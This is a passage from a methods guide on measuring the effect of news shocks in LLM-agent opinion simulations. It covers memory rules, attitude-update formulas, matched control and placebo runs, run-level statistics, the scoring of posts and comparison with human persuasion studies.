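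If agents retell the news in their own words, later agents may react to a different story. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, passed short news articles through chains of 30 rewrites by the same persona. After each rewrite, a model checked whether the text still gave the correct answers to ten factual questions. Averaged over the chain, the young-parent persona's rewrites lost 5.5 of the ten answers, while those by neutral news agencies and investigative journalists lost fewer than two. The study calls an average loss above three "propaganda", but it counts an omitted fact the same as a false one, so much of the loss may be ordinary shortening. People on social media also often forward the original link, which a simulator can reproduce by attaching the original report to every share.

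### How long the news stays in the prompt

After the first day, the program can keep the report in every prompt or leave it to the agent's memory. Reji keeps a description of the march, including its slogans and a mention of arson threats, in every agent's prompt on all fifteen days, next to that day's timeline entry. An agent on day 14 therefore reads about the march for the fifteenth time and doesn't have to remember it.

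Text can affect a model's answers just by being in the prompt. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gave eight models 24 everyday workplace decisions, with or without an account of someone else's good or bad experience. The accounts added no facts about the decision, yet they shifted the average rate of less cautious choices by about 25 percentage points in either direction, and by almost 50 points in the most extreme case. In a separate test with product reviews, praise for the worse of two products raised the chance of choosing it by 19 points, and criticism of it raised that chance by 17. These models had no personas and made single decisions, so the effects may differ in size in a simulated population. But an instruction to stay critical removed only about a third of the effect of the bad experiences and none of the effect of the good ones, so telling agents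 not to give old news too much weight probably won't solve the problem.

People also tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests for this effect in simulated social media users by comparing their ratings of a repeated statement with those of new ones, and reports effects that vary by model. Keeping the news report in every prompt could therefore make agents built on one model believe it more, without changing the beliefs of agents built on another.

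The alternative is to show the report once and rely on the agent's stored memory. As *Too Human to Model* (2025) points out, the researcher then has to date the stored items and tell the agents to use them. The rules for how long a memory stays available vary. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) has a mode that keeps only the most recent rounds of conversation. *GATSim* (2025), a traffic simulator, gives each memory a recency score that shrinks by a fixed percentage each day. The table shows how available a report remains under each rule. In the first two rows, 1 means the report is in the prompt and 0 means it no longer is. The five-day window is an invented example.

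| Rule | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in every prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last five days only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recency score, 0.95 a day | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Recency score, 0.90 a day | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

In *GATSim*, a memory's decay restarts whenever the agent uses it, so an event that keeps coming up may never fade. *MASS* (2026) makes forgetting probabilistic and strengthens an old memory when a similar one arrives, so a follow-up story can revive the memory of the first. Sukiennik and colleagues discard the articles and keep only the agent's opinion on each topic and its overall attitude from the year before.

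How long a news effect lasts in a simulation therefore depends largely on the memory rule the researcher chooses. Before reporting that the effect of a protest faded within a week, a researcher should show that it also fades that quickly under a different memory rule.

### A news source that responds

In all these designs, the news arrives on a fixed schedule. *IntervenSim* adds *source agents*, which play the media, the government, other institutions and opinion leaders. At each step, a source agent looks at the state of the event and the public's reaction, then either does nothing or chooses one of five actions: restrict the story, refute it, publicise it, respond to it or make a formal announcement. The public consists of about ten agents per event, each representing a social group. The source agents see the public's new reactions at the next step.

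The researchers tested the system on real online events, each with seven days of traffic data. The complete system's average percentage error in engagement was 9.6%, compared with 14.7% without the source agents. They also reran individual events with an action missing or moved. In a case about spoiled pork in a school canteen, the real traffic had two peaks, and the second disappeared from the simulation when they deleted the later announcement.

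This is reasonable evidence that later statements affect attention, but weaker evidence that they affect opinion, because the main scores measure views and other engagement. The builders say the baseline in those reruns used real timestamps, so the reruns seem to test how the public responds to a scheduled statement more than how well the source agents decide when to speak.

A responsive source also changes what "the effect of the news" means. If a hostile reaction on day 1 causes a government statement on day 2, the attitude on day 7 reflects both the first report and the statement. This combined effect is useful to a press office planning its response. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of the first report alone has to fix the later statements in advance.

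### Events that agents live through

People also form opinions about events that happen to them. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents work, buy goods, pay tax and receive a basic income for 150 steps while exchanging opinions about society. A rule-based firm sets prices and wages in response to what they do. Some agents held positive opinions when they were well off and negative ones when they were poor, while others stayed positive, negative or neutral throughout. Across 30 runs, polarisation was somewhat higher when wealth was more unequal, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.22.

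When prices swung more, fewer agents switched between positive, neutral and negative opinions. Hashimoto and colleagues compare this to a theory that people become more rigid under threat. But the population's opinions as a whole shifted slightly more at such times, so the agents' views were still changing.

Simulating an economy is useful for studying news shocks because a price rise keeps affecting an agent without any memory rule. A researcher could give one population a report that prices will rise and actually raise prices for another. However, the agents still experience the economy as text. The prompt includes whether the household is rich or poor, whether prices have been "strongly increasing", and a statement that consuming the good will make the agent happy. Opinions do not yet influence what the agents buy or how much they work, so a frightening report could not cause panic buying.

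### Asking the model for the new opinion

The most direct way to update an agent's attitude score after it receives the news is to ask the model for a new one. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), the program gives the model the agent's current stance, stubbornness and relationship to the sender, along with the incoming post. The model returns a new stance in words, which the program converts to a number. This method doesn't limit how far a well-argued post can shift the agent's stance.

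This design keeps no record of earlier posts. Each post either moves the agent to a different label or leaves its label unchanged, so ten mild arguments in the same direction may have no effect, though they might eventually persuade a real person.

Sukiennik and colleagues divide the judgement into stages. The model first decides whether the new articles contradict the agent's beliefs. If they do, the agent can revise the belief, find a reason to keep it, or dismiss the conflict as unimportant. The model then gives each topic in the news a change between −2 and 2, which the program adds to a running total. At the end of the year, the model receives these totals, the persona and last year's attitude, and answers a survey question on a four-point scale.

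Unlike a single number, the stages show where a change came from. But the totals never decay. If the news about Chinese politics is mildly bad every year, at −0.5, the total reaches −10 after twenty years. The agents ended up far more negative than respondents in the Pew Research surveys. The running total and how the model interpreted the articles may both have contributed to that.

### Calculating the opinion from a post

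Reji's program, discourse_sim, feeds the score of each agent's post into a formula. It reverses the scale of the opening example, so that +1 is strongly *against* immigration and −1 strongly for it. The daily update is

$$a_t = I\,a_{t-1} + (1-I)\,(0.4\,s_t + 0.3\,p_t + 0.3\,B_t)$$

Here $a$ is the attitude and $s$ is the score of the agent's own post that day. The inertia $I$ equals 1 minus half the agent's openness. The peer pull $p$ is the gap between the neighbours' average post score and the agent's attitude, multiplied by the agent's conformity and its trust in peers. The belief composite $B$ combines four beliefs:

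$$B = 0.3\,E + 0.3\,C + 0.2\,S - 0.2\,H$$

$E$, $C$ and $S$ are the beliefs that immigration threatens the economy, culture and security, and $H$ is the sense of humanitarian duty. The program clips attitudes to the range −1 to +1.

Consider an invented agent who is firmly against immigration, with an attitude of 0.75 and an openness of 0.4, so that its inertia is 0.8. Its post matches its attitude and scores 0.75, its neighbours exert no pull, and its belief composite is 0.50. The next attitude is

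$$0.8(0.75) + 0.2\,[0.4(0.75) + 0.3(0.50)] = 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69$$

The agent has become 0.06 less hostile to immigration in a day, although it saw no news and nobody disagreed with it. If its posts keep matching its attitude, the gap between its attitude and its resting point shrinks by 12% a day. The resting point, where $a = 0.4a + 0.3B$, is half the composite, or 0.25. After fourteen such updates, the attitude is 0.33.

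The peer pull is a difference between two attitudes, so it is zero when an agent agrees with its neighbours. The other two weights then add up to only 0.7, so the bracket is not an ordinary weighted average, even though all three weights (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) add up to 1. If the formula used the neighbours' average score instead of the difference, an agent among like-minded neighbours would settle at the full composite, 0.50, rather than at half of it.

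This affects every agent in two of Reji's groups, which together make up 45% of the population. His "far-right" agents start with attitudes between 0.5 and 1, but even with the most hostile starting beliefs he allows and a security belief of 1, the composite is 0.84 and the resting point 0.42. His pro-immigration agents start between −1 and −0.3, and their resting point can't be lower than −0.25 unless the security belief is negative. Every agent in both groups therefore starts further from zero than its resting point. Unless the posts are more extreme than the attitudes, the two groups drift towards each other from the first day, and a researcher could mistake this for reconciliation after the march.

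The news enters the calculation by two routes. One is the keyword count described in the section on choosing the event. At the highest emotional reactivity, three threat words in the day's entry raise the security belief by 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. This belief has a weight of 0.2 in the composite, the composite has a weight of 0.3, and this agent applies 0.2 of the total to its attitude, so the attitude rises by 0.18 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.002. The printed equations contain no decay for the security belief, so the increase lasts, but it raises the resting point only from 0.25 to about 0.27. They also contain no rule for news to change the economic or cultural belief, although many of the marchers were protesting about pressure on housing.

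The news affects the agent's attitude almost entirely through the other route, the text the model writes. A change of 0.1 in the post's score moves the agent's attitude by 0.008, about four times the effect of all three threat words. Neighbours' posts also carry the news, but only as numbers, because Reji's agents, unlike the bus driver in the opening example, do not read each other's posts.

Even by that route, the most inflammatory news can only slow this agent's move towards the centre. If the report led it to write the most hostile post possible, with a score of 1, its attitude would still fall to 0.71. If all its neighbours also wrote such posts, and the agent had the highest conformity and trust that Reji allows, its attitude would fall to 0.72.

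A smaller fault shifts scores in the same direction. When the program can't find a number in the model's answer, it records a score of 0, which means neutral. For the agent above, one unreadable answer doubles the day's fall from 0.06 to 0.12 and lowers the average that the agent's neighbours respond to. The program also takes the first number in the answer, so an answer that begins by restating the scale "from −1 to 1" would count as −1, the strongest possible support for immigration. It would be safer to mark unreadable scores as missing, ask the model again, and report how often scores are unreadable.

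Reji used Irish and European surveys to set the proportions of the four types of agent. However, the paper reports no simulated attitudes and no comparison with polls, so it gives no evidence that the weights reflect anything about people in Ireland. The equations are useful because he printed all of them, so anyone can do the arithmetic above before running a model.

Other designs use a formula for different parts of the update. *ScioMind* (2026) makes an agent's resistance to change depend on experiences in its long-term memory. *IntervenSim* asks the model for a new attitude when there is a discussion or a statement to react to, and otherwise averages the attitudes of groups with similar views.

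### A few language-model agents and many followers

The third design uses the language model only for a few influential agents and a rule for everyone else. Mou and colleagues built their 2024 simulator, HiSim, this way to save computation. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), a few hundred core users write posts, and each has a "mirror" in the rule-based population. At every step, the program scores the attitude in each core user's post and replaces the mirror's attitude with it, and ordinary users respond to the mirrors. The number of model calls depends only on the number of core users. *GASim* reselects its core agents during the run based on how varied the opinions around them are, because the best-connected users don't always lead a debate.

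The ordinary agents in these designs can't read the news and receive only a number from a leader. A nurse and a builder with the same score therefore respond identically to a report about hospital waiting lists. If the leaders misread the news, the whole population follows them.

An early version with strong constraints is FDE-LLM, from Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Social Opinions Prediction Utilizes Fusing Dynamics Equation with LLM-based Agents*. It simulates Chinese scandals in which an official statement or a new accusation overturned the first story. One agent in ten is a leader. A leader's new attitude is a weighted mixture of the model's judgement and a formula that keeps most of the old attitude and adds some influence from leaders with similar views. Followers have no model at all. They respond to neighbours within 0.5 of their own attitude, and then, with a probability of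 90% per round, their attitude decays:

$$O \rightarrow O\,e^{-0.5|O|}$$

A round represents one hour. Without influence from neighbours, a follower at 0.80 drops to 0.53 after one round and 0.33 after three. Yao and colleagues added this decay because attitudes on Weibo drifted back towards neutral once people lost interest. Their simulation matches that pattern well, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 on four events. But it assumes the return to neutral, so that return can't count as a finding.

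When Yao and colleagues used the language model alone, attitudes turned sharply and then stuck at the extremes. Removing the formula from the leaders also roughly doubled one measure of error on the Jiang Ping affair, from 0.37 to 0.75. This suggests that equations can reduce a model's overreaction. But some of the overreaction probably arose because they had given the leaders talkative, provocative personalities and allowed the model only three attitudes, −1, 0 and 1.

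### One reaction under three designs

The same reaction to the same news can produce very different results depending on the update design. Suppose a police statement contradicts an inflammatory rumour, and an agent with an attitude of 0.75 would respond at 0.35 after reading it. The table applies each design to this invented case for one step. In the direct design, the model outputs 0.35 as the new attitude. In Reji's formula, 0.35 is the score of the post, and the other values are those used above. In FDE-LLM, a leader moves from 0.75 to 0.35, and the figures are for a follower that starts at 0.75 and has that leader as its only neighbour, in a round when the decay applies.

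| Design | Without the statement | With the statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its opinion | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| Reji's formula | 0.69 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| FDE-LLM follower | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.03 |

The police statement has more than ten times as much effect in the first design as in the other two, where most of the movement would have happened without it. The follower drops from 0.75 to 0.48, but the statement caused only 0.03 of that 0.27 fall. A researcher who looked only at the follower's curve would attribute the whole fall to the police statement.

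Anyone using a formula can check for this before making any model calls by replacing the posts with fixed scores equal to the agents' starting attitudes, running the equations for the planned number of steps, and plotting the result. Any movement in the plot comes from the equations.

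## Measuring the effect of the news with control runs

Running the update formula on fixed scores shows how much movement comes from the formula alone. The language model also adds movement, because its answers can change between steps even when nothing has happened. To account for both, the researcher runs the whole simulation again without the news and subtracts the result from that of the run with the news.

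### Opinions that move without news

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) surveyed ten agents about subsidies for electric cars in each of 20 rounds. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, and the agents began with a range of opinions. In some runs, they also wrote statements and read each other's. In the control runs, they saw only the survey and their own earlier answers. The table shows the spread of opinion after 20 rounds, measured as the standard deviation of the agents' scores. The spread started at 0.47 in every case.

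| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Change since the start, with discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 | +0.02 |

All three populations were closer together after discussion than before it, and the Opus agents converged most. However, the Opus agents converged just as much without discussion, and the Sonnet agents ended further apart with discussion than without it. For the Sonnet agents, a before-and-after comparison therefore gives the wrong direction for the effect of discussion. With ten agents and five discussion runs per model, the smaller effects may be chance, but the drop from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion is hard to attribute to chance.

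The same thing can happen with news. A researcher who gave the Opus agents an article about car subsidies in round 1 and surveyed them in round 20 would probably find near-consensus, and might attribute it to the article.

### The effect at each step

Each run with the news shock needs a matched control run, with the same personas, starting opinions and network. The effect of the news at step $t$ is the mean attitude with the shock minus the mean attitude in the control run at the same step, averaged over all $R$ pairs of runs:

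$$E(t)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\bar{x}_r^{\,\text{news}}(t)-\bar{x}_r^{\,\text{control}}(t)\right]$$

Here $\bar{x}_r(t)$ is the average attitude score of all the agents in run $r$. The following numbers are invented.

| Day | With the news | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With the news, opinion on day 10 is back at its starting value, so a before-and-after comparison finds no remaining effect. In the control run, which has no news, opinion falls to 0.04 by day 10, so the news is still raising it by 0.06. On day 1 the two methods give similar estimates (0.12 and 0.13) because opinion has had little time to move on its own. The control matters more in longer simulations, where opinion has more time to drift.

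A few numbers summarise the whole curve. The peak is the largest effect in either direction, here 0.13, and the time to peak is the number of steps it takes to get there, here one day. The half-life is the time the effect takes to fall by half. If the decay is exponential, any two points after the peak give it:

$$h=\frac{(t_2-t_1)\ln 2}{\ln\,[E(t_1)/E(t_2)]}=\frac{9\times 0.693}{\ln(0.13/0.06)}\approx 8\text{ days}$$

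The formula gives a half-life even if the decay is not exponential. If the effect drops quickly and then levels off, the half-life depends on which two days the researcher picks, so it is better to report the effect on fixed days. The peak is the highest of fourteen noisy daily values, so it will usually be too high, and it will be above zero even if the news had no effect. Researchers can compare one set of control runs with another to see how large a peak arises by chance alone.

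An average can also hide opposite reactions. The 0.06 on day 10 could mean that everyone moved by 0.06, or that half the population moved by +0.20 and the other half by −0.08. The researcher should do the same subtraction within each group, such as each party's voters, and report the gap between the group effects. In the second case the gap is 0.28, which is probably the more interesting result for a divisive event. Groups of ten or fifteen agents will differ somewhat by chance, so the researcher should also compare two sets of control runs to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

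### What the control run should contain

The simplest control run leaves the news out. However, agents in the shocked run then read more text than agents in the control run, and may write more, which can change a model's answers whatever the text is about. A placebo run addresses this by giving the agents an irrelevant item of the same length, in the same place and on the same day, such as the bicycle-stand announcement in the section on choosing the event.

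An experiment on conversation shows how much the choice of control matters. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight agents built on one model discuss a community budget for 30 rounds. The agents filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. Their answers shifted by a total of 1.68 points across five traits, compared with 0.76 for agents that had the same briefing but no conversation. In a third set of runs, each agent generated the same amount of text alone, and the shift was 1.45. Generating text alone therefore accounted for about three quarters of the 0.92-point difference between the first two groups, and the remaining 0.23 was not statistically significant. A second budget problem gave almost the same figures.

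The control run should also include the shocked run's other news. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) measured how far an announced reference could steer a simulated market. When the agents also received news, the gain from the announcement fell from 0.306 to 0.183, and from 0.415 to 0.329 when the announced reference was a flipped version of the true one. The same event will therefore tend to look more powerful on a quiet news day than in a busy week.

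### Counting runs instead of agents

Suppose the researcher in the invented example has ten pairs of runs, and the ten differences on day 10 average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/√10, or 0.016. For ten pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26, so the effect is 0.06 ± 0.036, or between 0.024 and 0.096. The half-life is much less certain than the effect. Even if the day-1 effect were exactly 0.13, the limits of that interval would give half-lives of about four and about twenty days.

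The confidence interval should treat each run, rather than each agent, as one observation, because agents in the same run read each other's posts and their results aren't independent. If one agent happens to write something persuasive on day 2, it can move the whole population. Averaging out such accidents takes more runs, and adding agents to each run doesn't help. With 100 agents per run, there are 1,000 differences between an agent in a shocked run and the same agent in the control. If these have a standard deviation of 0.30, treating them as independent gives an interval of ±0.019, about half the correct width.

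Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run. The run is one experimental unit observed a million times. The guide recommends reducing each run to a single number and computing statistics from those numbers.

Zheng, Luo and Luu estimated this error for their populations of eight. The correlation between agents in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, so some conditions showed no sign of dependence. In the worst condition, treating the agents as independent overstated the effective sample size by a factor of 1.91. The usual formula for this factor is $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation, so when $\rho$ is positive the factor grows with the population. At a correlation of 0.13, a run with 100 agents contains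 about as much information as seven independent agents.

Counting each agent as an independent sample is easier to defend when agents don't influence each other, for example when each one reads a separate feed of real posts. If agents read what other agents write, it is safer to count each run as one sample.

Matching each shocked run to its own control also narrows the interval. Suppose the average attitude on day 10 varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the two runs in a pair correlate at 0.75 because they share a population. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.07² × 0.25), which is about 0.05, as in the example. Without pairing, it would be about 0.10, and the interval would widen to ±0.066, wide enough to include zero. Most of the benefit comes from the shared personas, starting opinions and network. Using the same random seed in both runs probably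 adds little after the first day, because the model's text soon diverges once the prompts differ.

However, each pair needs its own population. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares agents alone with agents in groups across 36 combinations of model, topic and seed. It warns that the 36 results are not independent replications, because there are only three seeds and each seed fixes the starting opinions and the networks. Similarly, ten pairs that reuse the same 100 personas give an interval for those personas only.

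The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect, but a handful is rarely enough. If five pairs all show an effect in the same direction, an exact two-sided sign test still gives p = 0.06, while six pairs that all agree give p = 0.03. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs, and uses 30 runs of its own simulated forum.

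### Survey answers

All of this assumes that the attitude scores are right. The most direct way to measure attitudes is a survey, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use a good one. Each agent rates six statements from 1 to 7, three in favour of the subsidies and three against. The program reverses the answers to the three against, averages all six, and converts the result to a scale from −1 to +1. An agent that answers 6 to everything scores exactly 0, so a habit of agreeing counts as neutrality rather than support. The researcher should therefore also check for agents that agree with both sides.

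Repeated surveys can change what they measure. In that study, the agents' earlier answers went back into their prompts, which may be one reason opinions moved without discussion. Zheng, Luo and Luu periodically asked agents about their beliefs without adding anything to the conversation history or memory, and other studies can easily do the same. Surveys also get opinions from agents that would otherwise have ignored the news, so they can overstate how many people an event affects.

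### Posts and the models that score them

Scoring posts avoids asking agents an artificial question, but agents don't post everything they would say in private. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), adversarial agents spread a false claim in group discussions. With three of them in the group, the other agents endorsed the claim publicly in 19.7% of the turns after they had seen it, but gave the false answer to 51.6% of the matching private questions. Counting only posts would have understated the claim's reach by more than half.

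Agents may also post things they would not say in a survey. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) studies this in language-model populations as pluralistic ignorance, where people go along in public with a view that few of them hold privately. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which real social media users were much more willing to voice an opinion when they believed their network agreed. News of a large protest could therefore change what agents post without changing their survey answers.

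An agent's survey answers and posts are both text that the model produced for a particular prompt, so neither is the agent's true opinion. The choice between them should depend on the human data, because survey answers best match a poll and agents' posts best match human posts. Collecting both is worthwhile if the budget allows, since a gap between them is informative.

Posts also have to be scored, and simple methods do this badly. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) tried several ways of detecting whether agents had adopted a piece of misinformation. A keyword search found no cases, although some posts closely paraphrased the claim. A semantic similarity measure could not distinguish endorsement from rebuttal. Two language models then labelled the agents' positions, but their labels matched in only 43.6% of cases and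 gave opposite results on whether the treatment had raised or lowered belief. Usman and Williamson decided not to rank the treatments.

Using the same model for the agents and the scorer is particularly risky. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models tend to give higher ratings to text from their own model families. Those ratings were of quality, but a model may also make the same mistakes when scoring opinions as when writing them. If it writes "I understand those who marched" to express hostility to immigration, it will probably also score that sentence as hostile, while many human readers would call it neutral. The scores would then match the opinions the agents were meant to express, which hides the error.

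One remedy, used in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), is to take a majority vote of three scoring models, none from a developer whose models are being scored. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models also favour the output of other models that behave like them. Comparing the scores with human ratings is a better check. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three annotators rated 200 texts that language models had also scored. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85, and 95% were within one point of each other. But only 80.5% were on the same side of neutral, which matters if the news moves opinion by a few hundredths.

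Subtracting a control run removes a scoring error only if the error is the same in both runs. If the news is about a protest, a scorer that treats the word "protest" as hostile will lower scores mainly in the shocked runs, where agents discuss it, and the error will look like an effect of the news. Researchers should therefore compare the scorer with human annotators separately for shocked and control runs, without telling the annotators which run each post came from.

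### Actions

The effect of news can be measured without a scorer by counting agents' actions. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, counted orders in a simulated stock market around the US tariff announcement of April 2025. They used a model released before the event and ran five trials without news and five with a headline about imminent tariffs in the prompts. The ratio of buy orders to sell orders fell from 0.99 to 0.51 for a chemical stock and from 0.73 to 0.45 for a technology stock. The control is essential for the technology stock, because agents placed more sell orders than buy orders for it even without the headline. Kuroki and colleagues report only averages, so the uncertainty is unknown, and they didn't test an irrelevant headline.

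Agents' actions can reflect the layout of the prompt more than the news. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave agents feeds of 40 real tweets at each of 20 steps and counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. Agents with unmodified control feeds engaged with news 0.027 times per step. Replacing two random tweets with news raised this to 0.227, and replacing four raised it to 0.363. Moving the two news tweets to the first and third positions raised it to 1.618. But 70% of engagement in the control feeds went to the first three positions, and a tweet at the top got the same engagement whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the model receives all 40 tweets in one prompt.

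Li, Wertz and colleagues also compared their results with a field experiment on YouTube that had increased the share of news in people's recommendations. In that experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the feed added 1.36 points to news' share of viewing. In the simulation, it added 1.33 or 1.11 points to news' share of engagement. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the increase would be 1.00 point even if agents clicked at random. Random clicks would include the same share of news as the feed.

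The study excluded agents that never acted. This was a mistake, because doing nothing is also a response to the news and should count as zero in this readout. If the 15,000 agents were split evenly among the groups, the exclusion removed about 18% of the control group but only 4% to 6% of the other groups. This probably made the effects look slightly too small.

An agent's actions can also disagree with its stated opinions, so an agent that says it is worried about a tariff announcement may not spend less. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models which kinds of people would be more trusting, then had the same models play 50 personas in a game where trusting a stranger meant sending money. The median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording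 of the question.

### A national emergency in every prompt

*EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used work decisions to measure the effect of a much larger event, the declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19. Its simulated economy has 100 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each month, a household decides how willing it is to work and how much of its income to spend, based on its wage and savings, prices, the unemployment rate and a sentiment index that the model updates. From March 2020 onwards, the researchers added the declaration to every agent's prompt and changed nothing else. They compared unemployment with that in a run without the declaration.

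Simulated unemployment rose sharply in early 2020, recovered only partly, and stayed above the control run through 2021. Liu, Cao and colleagues consider this consistent with the slow recovery of the real labour market, and conclude that a sentence in a prompt is enough to transmit a shock to a whole simulated economy. They give no figure for the effect and say that numerical accuracy was not the aim. They describe only one run with the declaration and one without, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

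The model's recall of the pandemic could explain much of the resemblance. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and its training data surely included a great deal about jobs in the pandemic. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models perfectly recalled some economic figures from before their training cut-offs. Comparing against a control run removes the effect of what the model recalls about 2020 in general, if both runs mention the same dates. It doesn't remove the effect of what the model recalls when it reads "COVID-19" and "national emergency", because only the shocked run contains those words.

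Associating the declaration with people staying away from work was enough to produce the rise in unemployment, even if the agents remembered no unemployment rate. EconAI's equations support this explanation, because they make pessimistic households spend less and become more willing to work, which should lower unemployment. The rise therefore probably came from the model's direct answers about work, which its memory of 2020 could influence.

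The timing is also weak evidence. The declaration stayed in every prompt until the end, so the agents read about the emergency as if it were new every month of 2021. Unemployment might have stayed high for that reason alone.

Three further runs would help to separate these explanations. The first would announce an emergency over an invented disease in the same words, the second would move the original declaration to a different simulated year, and the third would show the original declaration for only one month. If the invented disease produced the same curve, that would show the model can produce it without specific memories of COVID-19, although the curve could still depend on training text about epidemics in general.

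### Which agents pass the news on

Simulating how agents share news is narrower in scope than measuring its effect on their opinions, but it can show what drives their actions. The sharing experiment by Tian and colleagues, introduced in the section on delivering the news, used reports from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. The researchers simulated five peaceful protests and five violent incidents. They ran each simulation five times for 15 steps, with a new network and new personas every time.

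The 32 personality profiles combine five traits, each either high or low. One of the models that Tian and colleagues fitted to the agents' decisions estimates the probability that an agent shares a report each time the program asks:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-3.07+7.63\,O+2.50\,X+1.63\,A-0.97\,N-0.19\,C-1.22\,V$$

The variables $O$, $X$, $A$, $N$ and $C$ equal 1 if the agent is high in openness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism or conscientiousness, respectively, and $V$ equals 1 if the event is violent. An agent that is low in all five traits shares news of a peaceful protest with a probability of about 4%. High openness alone raises this to 99%, and the probability is still 97% if the news is about a violent attack.

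So one trait in the persona matters far more than what happened in the news. Real people's personalities influence what they share, but hardly to this extent, and the model probably treated the short description of the trait as an instruction. The coefficient for violence was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and it is based on only ten reports, even though the agents made thousands of decisions about them.

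Tian and colleagues then described the spread with a simpler model, which uses only the division into reluctant and willing agents. If $U_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to group $i$ and hasn't yet passed the news on, and $E$ is the share that has, then

$$\frac{dU_i}{dt}=-k\,\tau_i\,U_i\,E$$

Here $k = 5$ is the number of neighbours and $\tau_i$ is the group's sharing rate. The fitted rates were 0.013 for the reluctant group and 0.285 for the willing one. When half the population has shared a report, an agent in the willing group has roughly a 51% chance of sharing it in the next step, compared with 3% in the reluctant group. The willing agents therefore share early, and the curve flattens at 80% to 90% of the population.

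This model has two fitted parameters and missed the average curve by 0.022, while a 33-parameter version of the first model missed it by 0.041. The smaller model had an advantage in this comparison because Tian and colleagues fitted it directly to the curve, but fitted the larger one to individual decisions. Both models did worse on violent events than on peaceful ones.

An agent may share a report of an attack in order to condemn it, so sharing does not imply agreement. The experiment also has no placebo report, such as a notice about a new road, to measure how often an "open" agent shares reports regardless of their content.

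## Checking individual agents against real people

A control run isolates how much the news changed the agents, but researchers need human data to learn whether real people would have changed as much, and which people would have. The most demanding test compares each agent with one real person who read the same text, because errors that cancel out in a population average remain visible in individual comparisons.

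### How people respond to news

Many people never come across a given story, like the residents who knew nothing about a local topic (see the section on choosing the event). Those who do often talk about it without changing their minds.

In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) measured both responses in a field experiment. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and arranged for a few at a time to publish articles on the same policy area in a randomly chosen week. Publication added about 13,000 Twitter posts on the policy area over the week, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. The balance of opinion in the posts moved towards the articles' side by only about 2.3 percentage points. Some of that shift may have come from the articles prompting different people to post, rather than from persuasion.

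Survey experiments tend to find larger effects because everyone in the treatment group gets the text. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces or none. Readers moved about half a point towards the author's view on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. That half-point shift is equivalent to about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to +1. If only one person in five reads the piece, the population average moves by about 0.03.

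Other effects fade much faster. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised the timing and volume of about $2 million of advertising for a state governor and interviewed roughly 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effects soon disappeared. The effect of an argument that people have read closely may last longer than that of a short advertisement, so there is no standard half-life to build into a simulation.

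In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in which people often ignored new information or changed their beliefs only in small steps. In some studies, seeing opposing views reinforced people's original beliefs. A realistic population of agents should therefore include many that don't react to the news.

### First opinions

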